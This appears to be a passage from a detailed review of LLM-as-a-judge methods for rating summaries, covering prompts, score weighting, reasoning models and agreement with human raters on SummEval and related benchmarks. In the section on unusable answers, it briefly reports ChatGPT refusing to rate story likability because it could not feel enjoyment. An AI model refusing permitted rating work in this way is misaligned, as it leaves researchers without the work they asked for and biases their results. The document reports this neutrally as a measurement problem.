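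A single annotator may also find two scores acceptable, which *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) calls rating indeterminacy. An annotator who considers both 3 and 4 reasonable for a summary's fluency has to choose one, and so does the model. If the annotator always picks the lower score and the model the higher one, they will never match on such summaries, even though their assessments are the same.

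More annotators would not solve the problem. Suppose that 60% of people answer yes when asked whether a summary is fluent, and 40% answer no. This split could arise because each person thinks only their own answer is right, or because everyone finds both answers acceptable and a small majority happens to pick yes. Guerdan and colleagues prove that one can recover which answers raters found acceptable only if there is an option for every combination of acceptable answers, such as a "maybe" that means both yes and no are reasonable. A yes-or-no question needs only that one extra option, but a 1-to-5 scale has 31 possible combinations, so it's more practical to let raters mark every score they would accept, which Guerdan and colleagues call a response set.

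They tested the consequences on 11 rating tasks with eight commercial models. For SummEval fluency, they estimated how often a model that chose a negative answer would also have accepted the positive one. The estimates ranged from 0.10 to 0.53 between models. This variation could make agreement with single human answers a poor way to choose a model. By one such measure, GPT-3.5 Turbo was the best model for fluency, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave a better estimate of the proportion of fluent summaries. Choosing GPT-3.5 Turbo added 0.28 to the error in that proportion, on a scale from 0 to 1.

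The existing datasets contained only single answers from people, so Guerdan and colleagues had to simulate the human response sets under a range of assumptions. Their experiments show how much damage indeterminacy can do, but the actual damage in SummEval remains unknown. If they are right, comparing distributions of ratings, as Elangovan and colleagues propose, only partly solves the problem, because those ratings are also forced choices.

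### How often researchers check, and with how many ratings

Many researchers who use a model as an evaluator don't report comparing its ratings with people's. Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, analysed 3,334 papers on text generation from four conferences between 2020 and 2025. Of these, 679 used an LLM evaluator, and 254 of those (37.4%) explicitly validated it against human judgements. Another 179 had both model and human evaluations but didn't compare them, although in about three quarters of these the model and people rated at least one of the same qualities.

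Vaugrante and Hagendorff cite this analysis for a much lower figure, fewer than 8% of studies that use an LLM evaluator. But that percentage is the 254 papers as a share of all 3,334, most of which used no LLM evaluator. The correct figure is approximate, because Yang and colleagues used language models to read the papers. When people checked 90 of the papers, they agreed with the model about whether a paper contained a validation in 88.9% of cases.

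Validation can require few human ratings, but the number depends on the purpose. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends at least 30 human-rated texts for each condition and measure. Researchers should choose these texts at random and keep them separate from any they used to improve the prompt. They then use the human ratings to correct the model's average score. The simplest method is to calculate the human score minus the model score for each human-rated text, average these differences, and add the result to the model's average over all the texts. In the worked example, this correction would remove the model's surplus point.

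Thirty ratings are too few to establish how well the model agrees with people. If the observed correlation is 0.5, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.17 to 0.73 with 30 ratings, from 0.34 to 0.63 with 100, and from 0.42 to 0.57 with 400. In work with a different purpose, Guerdan and colleagues found that 100 texts with both a single answer and a response set were nearly as useful as response sets for the whole dataset.

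A weak model adds little even after correction. If a model rates *N* texts and people rate *n* of them, the human ratings are worth about

*n* / [1 − *r*²(1 − *n*/*N*)]

ratings, where *r* is the correlation between model and human scores. With 1,000 texts, 30 human ratings and a correlation of 0.5, roughly what GPT-4o reached on SummEval, the result is 40. The thousand model ratings have replaced about ten human ones. At a correlation of 0.8 the result is 79. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* sets the minimum at an *r*² of 0.2, a correlation of about 0.45. Below that, it advises researchers to improve the model and validate it again on new texts, or to discard its scores and analyse only the human ratings.

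## How does a language model produce a rating?

A language model writes its answer one token at a time. A token is a word, part of a word or a digit. At each step the model computes a probability for every token that could come next, and a program picks one. A rating is the number the model writes when prompted for one. The researcher decides what the prompt contains, how much the model writes before the number, and how to turn the output into a score.

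### Reusing the annotators' instructions

The simplest approach is to give the model the same instructions that a human rater gets. Chiang and Lee (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Be an Alternative to Human Evaluation?*, did this with 200 stories written by people and 200 by GPT-2, an older language model. Three English teachers and four newer models rated the stories from 1 to 5 for grammar, cohesiveness, likability and relevance to the idea behind the story. The models could answer in their own words.

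The two weaker models showed no clear preference between the human and the GPT-2 stories. The two stronger ones, ChatGPT and text-davinci-003 (a version of GPT-3.5), rated the human stories higher on all four aspects, as the teachers did, but they used the scale differently. The average likability rating for the human stories was 3.78 from the teachers, 3.99 from text-davinci-003 and 2.44 from ChatGPT.

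On individual stories, Kendall's tau between text-davinci-003's ratings and the teachers' average ranged from 0.12 for the grammar of the GPT-2 stories to 0.43 for their relevance. Between pairs of teachers, it ranged from 0.09 to 0.41, although the model was compared with an average of three teachers, which is easier to agree with than a single teacher.

Small changes in the prompt's wording had little effect on the ratings. When Chiang and Lee told text-davinci-003 that it was a human worker hired to rate stories, or asked it to explain its decision, its average scores changed by less than 0.1 points for grammar and cohesiveness and by at most 0.25 points for the other two aspects. It still rated the human-written stories higher.

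Even with identical instructions, a model's task differs somewhat from a person's. Teachers who rated stories said they needed to read five to ten before settling on a standard. A model usually rates each text in a fresh prompt, so earlier texts can neither influence its rating nor show it how good the other texts are. SummEval's annotators saw five summaries of an article side by side, while a model typically sees one at a time.

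### What a complete prompt contains

Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023), in *G-Eval*, introduced a method that later experiments have often reused. Their prompt for rating the coherence of a SummEval summary has five parts, paraphrased here:

1. **Task description.** The model will receive one summary of a news article and should rate it on one metric. It should read the instructions carefully and keep the document open while reviewing.
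2. **Aspect and scale.** Coherence, from 1 to 5, is the collective quality of all the sentences, as defined for SummEval's annotators.
3. **Evaluation steps.** Read the article and find its main topic and key points. Compare the summary with the article, and check whether it covers those points and presents them in a clear and logical order. Give a score from 1 to 5, where 5 is the highest.
4. **Texts.** The full article comes first, then the summary.
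5. **Output format.** A form headed "scores ONLY" ends with the word "Coherence" and a colon, and the model fills in what comes next.

The advice to keep the document open makes sense only for a person and probably comes from instructions for human raters. To rate another aspect, the researcher changes the definition, the steps and the last line of the form, then runs the model again. Rating all 1,600 SummEval summaries on four aspects therefore takes 6,400 prompts.

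Liu and colleagues had the model write the third part. They gave it the task description and the definition, added the heading "Evaluation Steps", and let it continue. They call this automatic chain-of-thought, which is a little misleading because chain-of-thought usually means that a model reasons about a specific case before answering. Here the model writes the steps before it receives any summary, and the same steps go into every prompt for that aspect.

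Generated steps can also change what the model is rating. The second step for coherence is to check whether the summary covers the article's key points, which SummEval treats as part of relevance. A model that follows this step may lower the coherence score of a well-organised summary because it leaves out the main news.

Chiang and Lee (2023), in *A Closer Look into Automatic Evaluation Using Large Language Models*, tested whether the steps help by having ChatGPT rate the SummEval summaries with and without them, allowing it to write only a number. With the steps, Pearson's *r* with the human ratings rose from 0.344 to 0.450 for coherence, from 0.328 to 0.370 for consistency and from 0.353 to 0.403 for relevance, but fell from 0.361 to 0.319 for fluency. All four changes were statistically significant. On a dataset of dialogue responses, the steps did not significantly change agreement on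 three of four aspects and lowered it on the fourth. Chiang and Lee point out that the steps often just paraphrase the instructions. With GPT-4, Liu and colleagues found only a small gain in average Spearman's rho, from 0.500 to 0.514.

Chiang and Lee also found a mistake in the published G-Eval prompt for fluency. It used a scale from 1 to 3 instead of 1 to 5, and its criteria were quite unlike those given to SummEval's annotators. When ChatGPT analysed the summary before scoring it, the original prompt led to significantly lower agreement with the annotators than Chiang and Lee's replacement, probably because a model that writes an analysis follows the stated criteria more closely, even when they are wrong.

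### The probability-weighted score

When the model reaches the blank in the form, the next token should be a digit, and the most direct way to get a score is to take the most likely one. Liu and colleagues noticed that this method scores many texts of different quality equally. On some tasks the model gives nearly every text the same score, such as 3, and it tends to write whole numbers even when the prompt asks for decimals.

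Their solution is to use the probabilities of all the scale points. If *p*(*s*) is the probability the model gives to point *s*, then

score = Σ *p*(*s*) × *s*

where the sum runs over all the points on the scale. The table shows how this works for two invented summaries.

| Summary | Probability of 3 | Probability of 4 | Probability of 5 | Likeliest score | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
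| A | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 4 | 4.2 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 4 | 3.8 |

For summary A, the weighted score is 0.1 × 3 + 0.6 × 4 + 0.3 × 5 = 4.2. Both summaries would get a 4 if the researcher used only the most likely digit. The weighted score separates them because the model assigns a higher probability to 5 than to 3 for summary A, while the reverse is true for summary B.

Like any average, the weighted score treats the points on the scale as evenly spaced. It also hides how the model spread its probability, since a score of 4 can mean that the model put all of it on 4 or split it evenly between 3 and 5. A model's uncertainty about its next token also may not resemble disagreement among people. *Beyond Single-Point Judgment* (2025) addresses this last problem by training a model so that its distribution of scores matches that of human ratings.

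Breaking ties can make a model look worse on some measures. With GPT-4, weighting raised G-Eval's average Spearman's rho slightly, from 0.502 to 0.514, but lowered Kendall's tau from 0.446 to 0.418. Liu and colleagues explain that tied pairs count as neither concordant nor discordant. A model that gives two similar summaries the same score avoids ranking them in the wrong order, while a weighted score nearly always ranks one above the other. Comparing the tau of whole-number scores with the tau of weighted ones is therefore unfair.

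### Sampling when the probabilities are hidden

Liu and colleagues could not get token probabilities from GPT-4 when they ran their experiments, so they estimated the probabilities by asking for each rating 20 times, then averaged the answers to get a score. If a summary got two 3s, twelve 4s and six 5s, its score would be 4.2.

Because samples vary, they can rank A and B in the wrong order. With the probabilities in the table, this would happen about 1% of the time with 20 ratings of each summary and about 9% of the time with five. With five ratings of each, the summaries would also tie about 12% of the time.

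The answers must also vary enough to reflect the probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how much they vary. At a temperature of 1, the program picks tokens with the probabilities the model computed. Lower temperatures favour the most likely token more strongly, and at 0 the program always picks it, which is called greedy decoding. At a temperature of 0.3, the expected averages for A and B would be about 4.09 and 3.91, so the gap would shrink by more than half. At 0, both averages would be exactly 4, no matter how many times the question was repeated.

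Chiang and Lee's results with ChatGPT fit this explanation. When ChatGPT used G-Eval's steps and wrote only a number, the correlation between its ratings and the human coherence ratings was 0.450 at a temperature of 1 and 0.356 at 0.3.

### How much the whole distribution helps

*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compared the average of the distribution with the most likely score on a larger scale. It used two collections of paired chatbot answers, RewardBench and MT-Bench, in which people had marked one answer in each pair as better. In the part of the experiment closest to summary rating, a model scored each answer separately from 1 to 9. The model earned a point if it gave the answer marked as better the higher score, and half a point for a tie.

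Across four models and several ways of asking, the average did better in 92 of 120 comparisons. When GPT-4o scored RewardBench answers separately without writing an explanation, using the average raised its accuracy from 84.0% to 88.0%. The accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, rose from 72.2% to 79.3%.

Nearly all of this gain came from ties. GPT-4o's most likely scores were tied on 17% of the pairs, and on those pairs the average favoured the better answer 72% of the time. A tie counts as half correct, so using the average adds 0.17 × (0.72 − 0.50), or about 3.7 percentage points, to accuracy. For Llama, which had 35% ties and 69% accuracy on them, the gain is about 6.7 points. When the most likely scores differed, the two methods were about equally accurate.

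Wang and colleagues also tried lowering the score of any answer the model was unsure about, in proportion to how far the distribution extended below its average. This raised accuracy on RewardBench by only about half a point.

Yamauchi, Yano and Oyamada (2025), in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested averaging on ratings from 1 to 5, though they too used chatbot answers rather than summaries. They sampled five scores for each answer and combined them in three ways. The table shows the correlation with human ratings when the prompt included a reference answer and a description of each score, and the model wrote feedback before scoring.

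| Method | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| One greedy answer | 0.635 | 0.593 |
| Most frequent of five | 0.647 | 0.625 |
| Median of five | 0.648 | 0.624 |
| Average of five | 0.666 | 0.641 |

The most frequent score and the median are nearly always whole numbers, so both are 4 whether a text gets five 4s or three 4s and two 5s. The gains from averaging are modest, but averaging requires no extra human ratings or changes to the prompt.

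### Asking for an explanation

G-Eval's form allows the model to write only a number. In their second paper, Chiang and Lee tried three alternatives with ChatGPT, leaving out the generated steps. For "free text", they replaced the form with a question, such as how coherent the summary is on a scale of 1 to 5. For "rate, then explain", they asked for the number and then the reasons. For "analyse, then rate", they asked for a concise analysis and then the number. They averaged 20 samples in every case. The table gives Pearson's *r* with the human ratings of SummEval.

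| Output | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number only | 0.344 | 0.328 | 0.361 | 0.353 |
| Free text | 0.460 | 0.476 | 0.477 | 0.324 |
| Rate, then explain | 0.557 | 0.473 | 0.451 | 0.509 |
| Analyse, then rate | 0.635 | 0.537 | 0.479 | 0.444 |

Both kinds of explanation raised the correlation on every aspect, and Chiang and Lee recommend always asking for one. But reasoning can't account for the whole gain, because a model writes from left to right and an explanation that comes after the score can't influence it. ChatGPT also mostly answered with just a number to both the form and the free-text question, yet its ratings matched people's better with the free-text question on three of the four aspects.

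Chiang and Lee suggest that a model told to explain its rating gives one that is easier to justify, and that such ratings tend to be closer to human ones. The free-text result suggests a simpler possible explanation, that the "scores ONLY" wording itself made ChatGPT's ratings worse. Their experiments don't show which explanation is right. The ratings with explanations were also more stable. When Chiang and Lee added a sentence telling ChatGPT to act as a professional human evaluator, G-Eval's correlation for coherence dropped from 0.450 to 0.308, while the analyse-first version's dropped only from 0.635 to 0.589.

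These results are from one 2023 model, and later work with stronger models found less benefit. Yamauchi and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.666 when GPT-4o wrote feedback before giving the score and 0.664 when it did not. Feedback helped only when the prompt was vague. It raised the correlation from 0.422 to 0.487 when the prompt included neither a reference answer nor descriptions of the scores.

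Wang and colleagues found that having a model write a short explanation before the score often made the score less accurate. When they took the average of the model's probability distribution over scores, models were more accurate without an explanation in 30 of 40 comparisons. On RewardBench, explaining first lowered GPT-4o's accuracy only slightly, from 88.0% to 87.4%, but lowered Llama 3.1 8B's from 79.3% to 72.7%.

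This seems to be because the explanation largely determines the score. Once a model has written that a text is clear but repetitive, one score becomes much more likely than the others. On the 1-to-9 scale, the standard deviation of GPT-4o's score distribution was about 0.8 points without an explanation and 0.3 with one, so averaging over the distribution adds little information.

This may also explain part of the conflict with Chiang and Lee's results. They averaged over 20 separately written analyses, some of which could be more favourable than others, so the model's uncertainty still affected the final score. Wang and colleagues used a single greedy explanation and read the probabilities after it. A researcher who wants both explanations and fine-grained scores should therefore sample several explanations, which takes more computation.

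### Models that reason by default

Many newer models are trained to write a long chain of reasoning before every answer. Larionov, Takeshita and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 vs. o3-mini*, gave G-Eval's prompts to several of these reasoning models and to similar models without this training. Three of the reasoning models were smaller models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. The table shows each reasoning model's Kendall's tau with the human ratings in SummEval minus its counterpart's, so a negative number means the reasoning model agreed less with the human ratings.

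| Reasoning model and counterpart | Coherence | Consistency | Relevance | Fluency | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-V3 | −0.081 | +0.234 | −0.143 | −0.199 | −0.048 |
| R1 Llama 70B, Llama 3.3 70B | −0.107 | −0.065 | −0.115 | +0.046 | −0.060 |
| R1 Qwen 32B, Qwen 2.5 32B | −0.079 | +0.091 | −0.100 | −0.067 | −0.038 |
| R1 Llama 8B, Llama 3.1 8B | +0.027 | −0.061 | −0.236 | +0.054 | −0.054 |
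| o3-mini (high effort), GPT-4o-mini | +0.161 | −0.188 | −0.059 | +0.048 | −0.009 |

All five reasoning models did worse on average than their non-reasoning counterparts, although the last pair was almost level. GPT-4o-mini is only a presumed counterpart to o3-mini. Relevance is the only aspect on which every reasoning model did worse. Reasoning didn't reliably help even with consistency, where the model has to check claims against the article. DeepSeek-R1 did far better than DeepSeek-V3 on it, but in three of the five pairs the reasoning model did worse. The consistency figures are unstable because SummEval's consistency scores are clustered near the top of the scale.

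Raising o3-mini's reasoning effort from low to medium to high barely changed its average tau, which stayed between 0.333 and 0.337. Most models in the study reasoned for longer about summaries that they then scored low, presumably because those summaries had more faults to discuss.

*SLMJury* (2026), a comparison of 16 small models, found a similar pattern. Phi-4, which doesn't reason by default, agreed best with the human ratings of SummEval, with a rho of 0.520. Three reasoning versions of Phi-4 came second, fourth and eighth. When the models were instead compared with large models' scores for chatbot conversations, one of the reasoning versions came first with a rho of 0.570, and the ordinary Phi-4 fell to ninth with 0.215. A model that agrees well with larger models may therefore not agree best with people.

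Reasoning helps with other kinds of evaluation. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) reports that a model averaged 84.45 on a multilingual version of RewardBench in its thinking mode and 75.57 without it. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) measured whether models contradicted themselves, not whether they agreed with people. Most models were less consistent when the explanation was removed, but on difficult comparisons a few of the strongest, such as DeepSeek-V3, stayed as consistent or improved slightly.

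So far, the evidence that reasoning helps is stronger for choosing between two answers than for rating summaries from 1 to 5. However, the summary results come from early 2025 models and small models, and may not hold for the much stronger reasoning models available at the end of 2026.

### When the answer isn't a usable number

A program has to find the score in whatever the model writes. In their first paper, Chiang and Lee deleted phrases such as "1-5" and "out of 5" from the answer, then took the first number left. Without the deletion, an answer beginning "On a scale of 1-5, I would give this a 4" would count as a 1. The rule can still fail, for example if the model mentions "2 errors" before giving a score of 3. Yamauchi and colleagues reduced this risk by having the model write a fixed marker before its score. Wang and colleagues could supply the opening words of the answer for models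 they ran themselves, so that the score had to come next.

Some answers contain no score. ChatGPT sometimes refused to rate how likable a story was because, as an AI, it could not experience enjoyment, so Chiang and Lee asked again until it gave a number. They also occasionally got scores that weren't on the scale, such as 4.5, and kept them because their instructions hadn't ruled out half points. A 0 or a 7 on a 1-to-5 scale is harder to interpret, because moving it to the nearest valid point assumes that the model meant an extreme score and had not misread the scale.

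Weighted scores have a less visible version of this problem. Suppose the model gives each of summary A's three scores 90% of its earlier probability and spreads the other 10% over words that aren't scores. The weighted score then falls from 4.2 to 3.78, even though the relative probabilities of the three scores haven't changed. Dividing by the total probability of the valid scores, here 0.9, restores the 4.2.

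Dropping failed answers is safe only if they are a random sample, which they often aren't. ChatGPT gave low likability scores to violent or rude stories, and Chiang and Lee note that a model may decline to rate texts that break its provider's content rules. If it refuses to rate the most violent stories, the average likability score will be higher than if it had rated them all.

Suppose a model rates 90 of 100 summaries, with an average of 4, and gives no valid rating for the other 10, which would have averaged 2. The true average is 3.8, but dropping the failures gives 4.0. Wang and colleagues gave the lowest score, 1, to any answer without a valid rating, which would give 3.7 here. That is closer to the true average, but it would be much too low if the ten summaries were good and the model had only failed to follow the output format. Asking the model again avoids both errors when it produces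 a valid rating, and publishing the number of failures for each system lets readers judge whether the remaining ones could change the ranking.

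## How closely do models match people on summaries?

The first strong results on SummEval date from 2023. GPT-4's scores, produced with G-Eval's prompts and 20 sampled answers per rating, had an average Spearman's rho of 0.514 with the human scores across the four aspects. *Human-like Summarization Evaluation with ChatGPT* tested ChatGPT on several kinds of human evaluation, including 1-to-5 ratings. In some cases, ChatGPT correlated better with people than existing automatic metrics such as ROUGE, which counts the words and phrases that a summary shares with a reference summary. Its explanations were consistent with its scores, but the results depended heavily on the prompt.

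Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2023) were more sceptical in *Large Language Models are Not Yet Human-Level Evaluators for Abstractive Summarization*. They agreed that ChatGPT and GPT-4 beat the usual metrics, but found that reliability varied with the aspect being rated and that the models rated different summarisation systems inconsistently. They warned that model ratings could become misleading as summarisation systems improved.

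Better systems would make this problem worse. Suppose a model rates system X 0.3 points too high and system Y 0.3 points too low. If people give X an average of 3.5 and Y an average of 4.5, the model gives them 3.8 and 4.2 and still ranks Y first. If people give them 4.3 and 4.5, the model gives them 4.6 and 4.2 and wrongly ranks X first. Rating more summaries would not help, because the error is the same for every summary a system writes. SummEval is an easy test in this respect, since some of its systems are much worse than others.

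### Three summary datasets in JUDGE-BENCH

In *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024) tested 11 models on JUDGE-BENCH, a collection of 20 datasets with human judgements of more than 70,000 texts. Three of the datasets, SummEval, NewsRoom and QAGS, contain summaries. For NewsRoom, crowd workers rated 420 news summaries for informativeness, relevance, fluency and coherence. For QAGS, they judged whether 953 one-sentence summaries were factually consistent with their articles.

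The researchers gave the models the annotators' instructions, where available, and told them to answer without explaining. If a model gave no valid answer, the researchers substituted a random one, which lowers the agreement of models that often refuse or ramble. The table shows the six models that gave a valid answer at least 98% of the time.

| Model | SummEval, Spearman's rho | NewsRoom, Spearman's rho | QAGS, Cohen's kappa |
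|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.35 | 0.59 | 0.72 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.44 | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.66 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 0.38 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| Command R+ | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| Estimated upper bound | none | 0.62 | 0.74 |

GPT-4o is first or joint first on two of the datasets and fifth of six on SummEval. In the alt-test experiments, its correlation with the SummEval experts was 0.54 rather than 0.35. Those experiments used a different prompt and Pearson's *r*, and they apparently pooled the four aspects. Pooling can raise a correlation because consistency scores are usually higher than coherence scores, and a model can match that pattern by rating consistency higher overall. Any single figure for a model's performance on SummEval therefore warrants caution.

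On NewsRoom and QAGS, the best models come close to the upper bound, which is meant to be the highest agreement expected of a model. The bound is the average agreement between one person's ratings and the combined ratings of everyone, including that person. Including that person raises the bound substantially when there are only three raters. If three people gave unrelated scores, each person's scores would still correlate at about 0.58 with the average, because each person contributes a third of it.

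NewsRoom's bound of 0.62 is barely higher than that, and its annotators hardly agreed with one another (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.11). Coming close to this bound is therefore weak evidence that a model rates summaries well. Bavaresco and colleagues also list NewsRoom among the datasets that may have leaked into models' training data. The QAGS result is more convincing because the annotators' alpha was 0.49 and GPT-4o nearly matched the bound, although its own answers didn't count towards the majority.

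Across all the datasets with graded ratings, every model agreed better with non-experts than with experts. Bavaresco and colleagues suggest that non-experts may rely on surface features that models also pick up, though they call this speculative. The expert and non-expert ratings mostly come from different datasets, so the tasks could also explain the difference. A comparison on the same summaries, described below, suggests the opposite pattern.

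### Which aspects models rate best

*SLMJury* gives results for each aspect of SummEval, but only for 16 small models, which have between 0.6 and 14 billion parameters. Agreement rises steeply with size at first and then more slowly. Within the Qwen3 family, average rho is 0.052 at 0.6 billion parameters, 0.219 at 1.7 billion, 0.430 at 4 billion, 0.453 at 8 billion and 0.487 at 14 billion. Phi-4, the best of the 16, reached 0.520, about the same as GPT-4 with G-Eval in 2023, although it is small enough to run on a single graphics card.

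| Model | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 (14 billion) | 0.619 | 0.555 | 0.423 | 0.482 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.599 | 0.521 | 0.370 | 0.459 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.534 | 0.478 | 0.357 | 0.443 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.466 | 0.495 | 0.344 | 0.416 |
| Phi-4-mini (3.8 billion) | 0.405 | 0.342 | 0.372 | 0.381 |

Six of the top eight models had their highest rank correlation with human scores on coherence. *SLMJury* describes consistency as the easiest aspect, and all eight models did have their highest Cohen's kappa on it when the researchers divided scores into good (4 or higher) and bad. Phi-4's kappa was 0.519 for consistency, 0.472 for coherence and 0.223 for fluency. The models were fairly good at separating faithful summaries from unfaithful ones, but most of the human consistency scores are 5, so there was little left to rank beyond that distinction.

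Fluency was the weakest aspect for most models by either measure, and *SLMJury* recommends having people check the models' fluency scores. But the human fluency scores are bunched near the top of the scale, so the low correlations may partly reflect this lack of variation, not just poor judgement by the models.

Noise in the human ratings explains some of the shortfall, but probably not most of it. If we treat the experts' alpha as the reliability of a single expert and assume that their errors are independent, a perfect rater would correlate with the three experts' average score at about 0.96 on consistency, 0.90 on fluency and 0.82 on relevance. The true limits are lower because the experts had discussed their scores, and ties lower the limit for consistency further. Even with a lower limit, Phi-4's correlation of 0.482 on relevance could improve considerably.

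Some models ranked summaries passably but gave scores that were far off. Qwen2.5 3B had a slightly higher rho than Llama 3.1 8B (0.322 against 0.293), but its mean squared error was 3.89, compared with 0.95 for Llama. The square roots of these values give a typical error of about 2 points for Qwen and 1 point for Llama. Most of the human scores are 4 or higher, so 2-point errors must usually mean that Qwen scored too low. Averaging might make its scores usable for ranking summaries, but a cutoff at 4 would reject many summaries that people considered good.

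Percentage agreement is misleading here too. Qwen2.5 1.5B agreed with people on whether a summary was good or bad 69.0% of the time and Qwen3 14B did so 68.7% of the time, but their kappas were 0.065 and 0.350. The smaller model's percentage agreement was probably so high because it rated most summaries as good, as people did.

### Do models and people find the same summaries hard?

A team that uses a model for most of its ratings may want to send the summaries that are difficult for the model to a person, but these may not be the ones that people find difficult. Cong and colleagues studied this with 17 open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) of 0.8 to 14 billion parameters. Each model received the article, a SummEval summary and the definition of one aspect, and returned only a number.

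The researchers fitted the Rasch model described earlier to the human ratings and the language models' ratings separately, then used it to calculate the score each rater was expected to give.

Suppose that quality minus severity and difficulty is 1, and that the four thresholds are −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5. Subtracting each threshold from 1 gives log-odds of 2.5, 1.5, 0.5 and −0.5 for the four steps. The most likely score is then 4, with a probability of 0.42. Scores of 3 and 5 each have a probability of 0.26, 2 has 0.06, and 1 has less than 0.01. The expected score is 3.87, but it falls to 3 for a rater whose severity is 1 unit higher.

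Cong and colleagues define the "residual hardness" of a summary on one aspect as

*H* = average over raters of |actual score − expected score|

If the lenient rater in this example gives the summary a 4 and the strict one gives it a 3, both ratings are close to what the Rasch model predicts and *H* is only 0.06. If the lenient rater gives a 3 and the strict one a 4, the ratings are still one point apart, but the difference is surprising and *H* is 0.94.

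The table shows how well people and models agreed on the quality of the 1,600 summaries and on the hardness of the 6,400 summary-aspect pairs. All the figures are Spearman's rho.

| Human raters | Models | Agreement on quality | Agreement on hardness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 experts and 5 crowd workers | All 17 | 0.371 | 0.089 |
| 3 experts and 5 crowd workers | The 7 with at least 7 billion parameters | 0.408 | 0.039 |
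| 3 experts | The 7 with at least 7 billion parameters | 0.688 | 0.092 |

Most of the rise from 0.371 to 0.688 comes from leaving out the crowd workers. Leaving out the ten smallest models adds 0.037, and then leaving out the crowd workers adds 0.280. Bavaresco and colleagues found the opposite across their datasets, but this result is better evidence about summaries because both comparisons use the same texts. It also fits the near-zero correlation between SummEval's experts and its crowd workers.

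The 0.688 is not comparable with the correlations of about 0.5 for individual models, because each quality estimate behind it combines 28 ratings by models (seven models, four aspects) and 12 by experts, which cancels out much of the random error. It shows how well a panel of small models can judge the overall quality of a summary, but a single model's fluency score will be much less reliable.

Agreement on hardness was close to zero in all three comparisons. To see where the groups differed, Cong and colleagues compared their hard combinations, those with an *H* above the group's median. This definition makes about half of all combinations hard for each group, so the percentages show only how the hard combinations are distributed among the aspects.

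| Aspect | Hard for people | Hard for models |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 57.3% | 34.8% |
| Consistency | 50.8% | 74.7% |
| Fluency | 48.9% | 48.9% |
| Relevance | 43.0% | 41.6% |

The models' scores depart most from expectation on consistency, where the gap is about 24 points. It grows to 26 when the seven larger models are compared with the experts alone. Cong and colleagues suggest that checking each claim against the article is demanding for the models. For coherence, they suggest that people may apply more varied standards.

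A summary can count as "hard" on an aspect even when the raters agree and are right, though, because the Rasch model used here gives each summary one quality value for all four aspects. Suppose a summary is well written but false, and every model gives it a 5 for fluency and a 1 for consistency. Both scores are far from the expected ones, so the summary counts as hard on both aspects. An aspect can also look easy if all the models make the same predictable mistake.

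A check by Cong and colleagues suggests this matters more for the models than for people. Among people, hardness correlated with agreement on the same summary and aspect at between −0.83 and −0.87, so people nearly always disagreed on the hard cases. The correlation was weaker among models, at between −0.37 and −0.62. Some of the 74.7% may therefore be summaries whose consistency differed from their general quality, and the models' ratings reflected that difference.

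The researchers also tried to predict which cases would be easy for people but hard for models, which made up 23.3% of the total. They trained a simple classifier on the words of the summary and the article, their lengths, the number of digits and negations in the summary, and whether the summary was extractive, meaning copied from the article's sentences. Given one case from this group and one from outside it, the classifier would pick the right one 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For relevance it reached 72%. For consistency, the number of digits was among the most influential features, which would make sense if the models fail to check names and figures. Using the classifier to choose which cases to send to a person would work slightly better than choosing at random, but it would still miss many of the cases people should see.

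These results don't show how a much stronger model would behave. The largest models in the study had 14 billion parameters, and all the models had to answer immediately. Leaving out the smallest models didn't improve agreement with people on which summaries were hard, but the remaining range, from 7 to 14 billion parameters, is too narrow to extrapolate to models with hundreds of billions. A stronger model might check claims well enough to remove the problem with consistency. It might also disagree with people about which summaries are hard, for reasons that don't show up in tests of small models.

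### Newer summaries

SummEval's summaries come from systems built in 2020 or earlier and have faults such as repeated words, confused pronouns and invented facts. A model that can spot these faults may not be able to tell which of two summaries by recent language models is better, because those summaries are usually fluent and differ in subtler ways.

Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026), in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, collected human ratings of such summaries. Five models released by early 2026 summarised texts from five datasets: Chinese web novels, research papers rewritten for the public, groups of news articles about the same event, recorded scientific talks, and European Union laws in 24 languages. Each text also had a human-written summary. For 1,820 texts, three crowd workers saw all six summaries together and rated each from 1 to 5 for informativeness (similar to SummEval's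 relevance), faithfulness, coherence and conciseness, then ranked them overall.

The same five models then did the annotators' task. The table gives Kendall's tau between each model's ranking of the six summaries and the annotators' ranking, averaged over the texts.

| Model as rater | Informativeness | Faithfulness | Coherence | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
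| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.65 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.61 |

These figures are far higher than any reported for SummEval, where GPT-4 averaged 0.418 with G-Eval and o3-mini reached at most 0.337. The newer models are surely better raters, but several features of the study also raise the figures.

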